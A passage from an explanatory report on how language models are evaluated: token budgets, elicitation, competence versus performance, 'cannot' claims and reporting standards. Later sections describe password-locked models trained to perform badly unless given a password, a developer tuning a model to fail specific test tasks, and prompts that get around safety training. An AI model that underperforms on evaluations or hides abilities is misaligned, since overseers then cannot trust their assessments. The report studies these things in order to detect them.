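McFadyen and colleagues estimated that, from the oldest model to the newest, the share of tasks that a model could solve in at least two runs rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and 25 on TerminalBench, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 public problems, some of which the newer models may have seen in training.

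Newer models were more consistent on the tasks they could solve on every benchmark analysed except HealthBench. They did not always use fewer tokens. On HLE and TerminalBench, they tended to gain less from repeated submissions, probably because they solved more tasks on the first attempt.

### One long run or ten short ones

A tester with a fixed number of tokens can spend them on one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. A long run lets the model build on earlier work, while a fresh start can free it from a bad approach. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full budget with ten runs at a tenth of it each, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded:

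| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs pull ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million tokens |

Short runs worked best on the two question-and-answer benchmarks. On the others, a model may need hundreds of thousands of tokens to explore the files or test an idea, so splitting a small budget into ten runs leaves each one unfinished. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

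The HealthBench result is probably too high. Another language model scored the answers, and about a third of the time its scores differed from those of two stronger judges by more than 0.2, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions. They would cancel in an average, but this comparison takes the best of several answers, so it tends to pick answers that were scored too high.

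For this analysis, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least 0.38. With grading errors of the measured size, an answer that deserves 0.30 would pass about 35% of the time. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten such answers would pass about 99% of the time. In practice the errors tended to occur on the same questions, so the real probability is lower. The HLE judge almost never accepted a wrong answer, so the gain on that benchmark is more reliable.

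### How far budgets matter in cybersecurity

AISI had already found large effects of this kind in cybersecurity tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes its work with the company Irregular on models from before and during November 2025. The newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

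Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, so each adds about 5.4 percentage points. On the same trend, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per run.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeed. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average, so if 30% of runs succeeded, each success would cost about $33. AISI suggests looking for the token budget with the lowest cost per success, because a very small budget makes successes rare and therefore expensive, while a very large one wastes money on runs that have already gone wrong. This is useful for estimating what an attack would cost, but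 the model may still be able to solve more tasks with a larger budget, at a higher price.

The right budget also changes as models improve. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in one AISI test suite with only 2.5 million tokens each. Longer attacks, such as The Last Ones, remained harder. According to AISI, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

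### Plotting performance against tokens

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve instead of a score at one budget. For tasks that are either solved or not, the height of the curve at a budget of $t$ tokens is

$$S(t) = \frac{\text{runs that reach a correct answer within } t \text{ tokens}}{\text{all runs}}$$

Suppose a tester makes five runs of up to 10 million tokens each. Three reach a correct answer, after 200,000, 900,000 and 6 million tokens, and two do not. The curve of success rate against token budget rises to 20% at 200,000 tokens, 40% at 900,000 and 60% at 6 million, then stays flat. One set of long runs therefore gives an estimate for every smaller budget. These estimates rely on the model working the same way under a tighter limit, but a model told it had only 500,000 tokens might have submitted an answer sooner.

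These curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each tenfold increase covers the same distance. If the curve is still rising at the right edge, the final score is probably below what the model could reach with more tokens. A flat curve is harder to interpret. On HLE without feedback, 98% of runs ended because the model kept repeating an answer, so a larger token limit would have changed little, but feedback or a different scaffold might have helped.

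AISI publishes such a curve for The Last Ones, averaging the steps completed over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. With a small enough token budget, the two models would have looked about equally capable.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs can rise because models are completing larger tasks, so a rising curve may not mean that a model is thinking harder about the same problem. Suppose a model spends $1 on work that a person would charge $50 to do, and $10 on work that a person would charge $500 to do. The larger task costs ten times as much, but the model spends 2% of the human cost on each. A tester can tell the two explanations apart by plotting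 separate curves for tasks that take people different amounts of time.

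## From a score to a claim about a model

A minimal run supports a statement such as "run this way, this model answered 62% of these questions correctly". People usually want to make a broader claim, such as that a model can or cannot do a task, is better than another model, or is reliable or safe to release, or that models are improving. Each of these claims needs evidence beyond the score.

### What a success or a failure shows

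Let $A(c)$ be a model's expected accuracy under a setup $c$, meaning a particular choice of decoding rule, prompt, tools and so on. Let $C$ be the set of all setups that a tester could use. The minimal setup belongs to $C$, so

$$\max_{c \in C} A(c) \;\ge\; A(c_{\text{minimal}})$$

The expected score of a minimal run is therefore a lower bound on the best performance anyone could get from the model. The best performance can be much higher, as the results on GAIA and the AI Security Institute's tests with larger token budgets showed.

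The greedy score is not a lower bound on sampled accuracy, because sampled accuracy is an average, not a maximum. On the second worked question, sampled accuracy was far below the greedy score.

If a model answers correctly under greedy decoding, sampling can also produce that answer, because the usual sampling rules never exclude the top-ranked token. The probability of a correct sample is therefore above zero, but it may be so small that getting one would take an enormous number of attempts. If the greedy answer is wrong, the chance of a correct sample could be anything from zero to well over half.

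How much a single result should change a tester's mind depends on two probabilities. Let $h$ be the chance that a model with the ability passes, and $l$ the chance that a model without it passes anyway. If the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the ability or lacks it, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{h}{h+l} \qquad P(\text{able} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{1-h}{(1-h)+(1-l)}$$

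Here are four invented cases:

| Test | $h$ | $l$ | Chance of ability after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal run, open question | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |
| Minimal run, four options | 60% | 25% | 71% | 35% |
| Minimal run, answer possibly in the training data | 60% | 50% | 55% | 44% |
| Thorough elicitation, open question | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

When it is an open question whether a model has an ability, passing a minimal run is strong evidence that it does, and failing is fairly weak evidence that it doesn't, because a model with the ability still fails such a run four times in ten. Guessing and memorisation weaken the evidence from a pass. To make a failure strong evidence, the tester has to raise $h$, which is the purpose of elicitation, the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can.

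Memorised answers are hard to rule out. In its March 2024 elicitation guidelines, METR, an organisation that tests what advanced AI models can do, asks evaluators to find specific evidence of memorisation before they discard a result, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution, or a high score from a model whose reasoning on the task was poor. Doing unusually well on one task is not enough. If a minimal run records only a final answer, the evaluator lacks some of this evidence because there is no reasoning to inspect.

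### What it means to have an ability

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction to explain why people who know their language still misspeak and get lost in long sentences. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected the distinction.

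He borrows his method from the study of infants and animals. Babies stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. This suggests that they drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. In other cases, the failure remains after researchers remove the obstacle. Chimpanzees might fail to learn speech only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which is better evidence of a missing ability than a chimpanzee's failure to speak.

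Firestone also describes a machine failure that seemed to reflect a deep limitation. Researchers trained nine then-current image-recognition networks on visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and poor visual acuity could not explain the difference in their performance.

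*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. When a model fails a minimal run, the paper suggests listing the obstacles the setup created, such as an unfamiliar answer format, no room to reason or a tight length limit, then removing them and testing again. If the model still fails, that is much better evidence that it lacks the competence.

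What counts as an obstacle is not always obvious. The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was partly about whether the lack of a code tool hid an ability or was a fair part of the test. The distinction between performance and competence does not settle this, so the tester has to say which ability the test is meant to measure.

Philosophers have also often analysed ability in terms of trying. On this account, someone can swim if they would swim when they tried. By analogy, a language model can do a task if there is some setup in which it reliably succeeds whenever it is trying to do that task. "Trying" here means that the best explanation of the model's output is that it is doing the task, and doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

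Suppose a model answers "57" when asked for 23 + 34. A tester can check whether it is adding by changing the input. If it is, the answer should change to 58 when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when the question asks for "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that was told to answer 57 to everything would fail the first check, and so would a model that had memorised the answer to this one question and could not add.

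On this account, a failed minimal run may not be evidence about the ability, because the model may not have attempted the task. A good example is the six models in the tests by Lunardi and colleagues that apparently chose the same option every time. Also on this account, solved examples help by making a model more likely to attempt the right task, while a chain of thought helps by making it more likely to succeed when it attempts that task.

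Even a genuine failed attempt shows only that a model fails in one setup, while saying that it "cannot" do the task means that it would fail in every setup. This account is generous to models, and a defender could excuse any failure by saying that the model wasn't really attempting the task. The check with changed inputs limits that excuse but doesn't remove it, because a confused attempt at the task can produce text similar to an attempt at a different one.

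When a model refuses a harmful request, such as one for malware, the refusal is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability. If training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt to write malware, the model might still succeed if it tried, but nobody could make use of the ability. In practice, safety training is not that reliable, and people keep finding prompts that get around it.

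### What a "cannot" claim needs

Repeated sampling is the simplest way to get stronger evidence than a single failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, counts a problem as out of a model's reach if 128 sampled attempts all fail. By the rule of 3, the model's chance of success is then probably below about 2.3%. The paper counts a problem as feasible only if the chance of success exceeds a set margin, so that one lucky guess doesn't qualify. Problems in between belong to neither group. The standard is clear, but it covers only the prompt and tools used in those attempts.

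METR's guidelines address the rest of the setup. They aim to measure what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement by its users or developers, without making the evaluator carry out all of that work. The evaluator starts with basic elicitation, which includes at least some extra training in following instructions and using tools. The model should also be able to reason in writing, use a computer's command line and manage tasks too long for its memory. The evaluator then works on a set of practice tasks, looks at why the model fails, and sorts the failures into three kinds:

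| Kind of failure | Examples | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and unrelated to ability | The model refuses on ethical grounds; a bug cuts off the instructions; the model submits an answer unchecked with plenty of tokens left | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a technical concept, or has trouble using information from earlier in the task | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let it stand in the final test |
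| Tradeoff: a fix would help here but might do harm elsewhere | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks and let any remaining cases stand |

A minimal run falls short at the first stage because it gives the model no tools and may leave it no room to reason. It also has some of the problems that METR says evaluators should fix. For example, the model has no separate chance to check its answer, and a badly formatted answer counts as wrong.

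At the end, the evaluators read every final-test run that scored below the maximum and describe what went wrong. They also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR does not ask them to prove that none exists, because another team might try a hundred ideas and find one that works. Ideally, another team does try, and its results can be compared with the declaration.

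The guidelines give evaluators a lot of discretion, and evaluators can overstate a model's ability by counting a run as a success because its failure looked spurious, or understate it by ignoring a fixable problem. METR acknowledges that when it published the guidelines, it had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them or confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure behave as expected.

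One check METR proposes is to run the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. Because the tester knows the model has the ability, this shows whether the procedure can find it. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) tested elicitation methods on such models and on a new kind designed to be harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but for writing code, only further training recovered it from the new kind of model. The paper recommends further training as the first choice where possible.

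The result shows that an ability can stay hidden despite a serious search with prompts, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary models, because the researchers hid these abilities on purpose. Outside testers can't always follow the recommendation to train a model further, since doing so with a commercial model requires its developer's cooperation.

To defend a claim that a model cannot do a task, testers therefore need to describe how they tried to get it to succeed. For example, they might report that the model solved none of 40 problems in 128 attempts each, with code execution and a budget of 10 million tokens, after they had fixed the formatting errors and tried five prompts. Readers can then judge whether the testers missed anything obvious.

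### "A is better than B"

When two models take the same minimal test, the result supports the claim that one does better under that setup, within the limits of noise. But even a shared setup can be an unfair test of their abilities, as the results on bare prompts showed.

Firestone describes a similar problem in research on vision. People can recognise an object in a small piece of a photograph until the piece shrinks past a certain size, and then their accuracy drops sharply. The accuracy of image-recognition networks declined gradually on the same pieces, which seemed to show a fundamental difference, but the researchers had chosen the pieces using human viewers. When another team made the comparison fairer by testing the networks on pieces chosen for them, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

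The equivalent for language models is to compare models using the best setup for each. The trying-based account of ability leads to the same recommendation, provided the model is actually doing the task, which rules out a prompt that contains the answer.

However, when each setup is tuned separately, a tester who spends a week on one model and an hour on another will mostly measure the difference in effort. A developer comparing its own model with a rival's has a reason to put more effort into its own. A shared minimal setup leaves much less room for favouritism. It suits decisions such as which model to use with a fixed prompt in an existing product, provided that the test and the product use the same settings. Tuned setups are better for finding out which model could do more. If the two kinds of setup rank the models differently, or if the ranking changes with the number of attempts, neither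 model is simply better, and the tester should say what each is better for.

### "Models are improving"

A higher score on the same test can mean that newer models solve more problems, or that they solve the same problems more consistently. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary model that makes four attempts at each of ten tasks. The paper is about scores that fall when the conditions get harder, but the arithmetic works in both directions:

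| | Tasks solved on every attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 | 9 | 90% |
| Loses abilities | 6 | 6 | 60% |
| Loses reliability | 0 | 9 | 60%, if 24 of the 40 attempts succeed |

With one attempt per task, both weaker versions would score about 60% on average. A rise from 60% to 90% could therefore come from either of two improvements. The model might be solving three tasks it couldn't solve before, or more reliably solving nine tasks it could already solve some of the time.

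The setup also changes over time, even if testers try to keep it the same. Many leading models no longer allow greedy decoding, so a chart that runs from greedy scores in 2023 to scores for these models partly shows the change in settings.

A bare prompt can exaggerate progress over time because older models depended more on the solved examples and requests for reasoning that it leaves out. Some of the rise in bare-prompt scores therefore comes from developers moving that help from the prompt into training. A minimal run can also understate progress. In some of the AI Security Institute's tests, newer models gained the most from large token budgets, and a minimal run ends before they can use them. To measure how much the best obtainable performance has improved, testers would have to elicit it as carefully from old models as from new ones.

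### "It is reliable" and "it is safe to release"

One attempt at each task is not enough to measure reliability, for the reasons given in the section on pass^k. But a greedy score of 95% on a large set of realistic requests does estimate how often a product that decodes greedily will be right.

A decision to release a model raises two further questions. One is how often the model will do harm in ordinary use. A test without failures puts an upper bound on that rate only if the tester samples from the model as the product will, on requests like those users will make. The other is what someone who wants to do harm could get the model to do. Answering this requires an upper bound on the model's abilities, but a minimal run gives only a lower bound.

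METR lists three reasons for measuring more than what the model can do as it stands. Someone may train it further, which anyone can do if its weights are public or stolen. Once many people have access, some will try prompts and tools that the evaluators did not. Finally, a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the dangerous ability. Active elicitation makes this harder to hide.

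A model that refuses every request for help with an attack could score zero in a minimal run and still have the skills to carry out the attack. The score would be evidence about its refusals, which also matter, but not about the damage it could do if someone bypassed them.

A bad result is more informative than a good one. If a model responds to a bare question with detailed instructions for making a weapon, that is enough to show a problem without trying better prompts. A bad result from a minimal run can therefore justify delaying a release, but a good result is a poor reason to approve it.

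### From one model to "AI"

Readers and researchers often generalise from the tested model to AI as a whole. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how common this is in published research. They found 112,303 papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and identified 18,574 that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.

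One study compared the best model in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Across the 12,668 papers for which the gap could be calculated, the median was 10.45 points, which is more than the roughly 8 points by which Claude Opus 4.5 leads Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year, while the best available model was improving by about 12.5. In 2025, the best model in 810 of 8,775 papers was still GPT-3.5 or older, although many of those papers named only "ChatGPT", which the study counted as GPT-3.5.

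The size of the gap depends heavily on an assumption about dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text said when the tests took place. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, unless the model came out later than that. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumed time between test and publication | Median gap in index points |
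|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: only papers that give a date | 3.52 |

The figure of 3.52 comes from 746 papers whose authors may have been more careful than most, so it may not hold for the rest. But it suggests that researchers chose less outdated models than the headline figure implies. The figure with no delay is roughly the one that matters to a reader, because it compares the tested model with the best one available the day the paper came out.

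An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of this rose by about 23% with each year of publication. A language model from DeepSeek sorted the abstracts and labelled about 42% of them as general, but it missed about a quarter of the general claims. Gringras and Salahshoor corrected for this using 231 papers they had labelled themselves, which raised the estimate to 52.5%. Using only one researcher's labels would have given 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the researcher. The sorting also doesn't distinguish general claims based on a dozen leading models, which may be quite reasonable, from those based on a single old one.

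The audit found no clear evidence that papers reporting failures tested weaker models than papers reporting successes. The estimated difference was −0.29 points, in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. The labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than the researchers had required in advance, so the audit could have missed a small effect.

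They also illustrate how the effects of outdated models and bare setups can compound. If nine independent shortcomings each leave 90% of a model's performance intact, only 39% remains, because 0.9⁹ is about 0.39. In their main example, a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified falls to 9.9% after nine such steps. Six of the steps are estimates based on related comparisons, and the three that come from direct measurements also involve a change of model, so the example does not measure how much a minimal setup lowers a score.

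Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they did not repeat any of the audited studies with a newer model or a better setup, so they don't know which conclusions would change. A paper on an old model may be correct about that model, and a newer model may fail in the same way. Their search also found only an estimated 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas they checked. The audit shows that many abstracts claim more than the tests behind them can support, but not that the claims are false.

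### What papers disclose

A reader can correct for an old model or a bare setup only if the paper describes them. Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of 524 papers that tested a model capable of reasoning and had readable full text reported whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, the share was 2.2%. Most papers (71.9%) described how they prompted the model, but only 5.6% of those testing models that could use tools reported whether the model had any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied to their model. Full text was available for about a quarter of the papers, with medicine and education overrepresented, so these rates may not hold for the whole literature.

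Papers that introduce benchmarks also leave out important details. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave results about ten points apart for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified. They couldn't tell which figure to cite. They then scored twelve well-known benchmark papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on how fully each described the benchmark, the scaffold, the model settings, the costs and the reasons for failures. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models.

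Moghadasi and Ghaderi give half marks for settings to a paper that says only "we use greedy decoding", because it leaves out the software that ran the model, the limit on answer length, and the number of attempts behind each score. For a commercial model, the paper should also give the date, because a provider can put a different model behind the same name. The original SWE-bench paper, for example, reports greedy decoding and one solution per problem, but they found no date and no name for the software. Only two of the twelve papers got full marks for their settings.

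A single person scored all twelve papers in one pass, and some decisions were close. The SWE-bench paper got zero for its scaffold because the testing method it describes involves no agent, and the researchers accept that another auditor might have marked the category as not applicable. The averages are therefore rough, and they measure only whether a paper describes its tests, not whether the tests were good.

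Checklists could make such omissions less common. Medicine already has several for research on AI, but they cover clinical trials, prediction models, decision support and diagnostic accuracy. Gringras and Salahshoor argue that none of them fits the most common kind of study, in which researchers take an existing language model and test it on a task. They propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. It covers most of the choices that define a minimal run:

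| Choice | What VERSIO-AI 1.2 asks for |
|---|---|
| Decoding and attempts | Sampling settings and the number of runs per question (item 12) |
| Prompt | Prompting strategy (item 11) |
| Reasoning | Whether it was on, and the effort or thinking budget (items 7 and 8) |
| Tools | Tool use and retrieval (item 9) |
| Feedback | No separate item, though item 10 covers scaffolds and exchanges of several turns |
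| Token budget | The thinking budget only (item 8) |

Other items to report are the exact model version, the test dates and the reason for choosing that model over a stronger one from the same developer.

The researchers want journals to reject papers without review if they omit the exact model version, whether reasoning mode was on, or whether the claim concerns the best available models, models in common use or one particular class. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. The list does not include the decoding rule or the number of attempts, so a paper could meet the requirements without specifying whether its score came from one greedy answer or an average of sixteen samples.

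VERSIO-AI is still a proposal. In the September 2026 version of the audit, the researchers invite comments for 60 days and expect changes to the item on sampling settings. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule for rejecting papers, based on the model version and test date, and they have not yet reconciled the two. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028.

Even before a final version, authors can describe a minimal run in a short paragraph that gives the model's exact identifier, the provider or software that ran it, the dates, the temperature, the number of attempts, the full prompt, the length limit and the scoring rule. They should also state that the model had no tools or feedback and whether its reasoning mode was on. Another researcher can then change one setting at a time and check whether the conclusion still holds.
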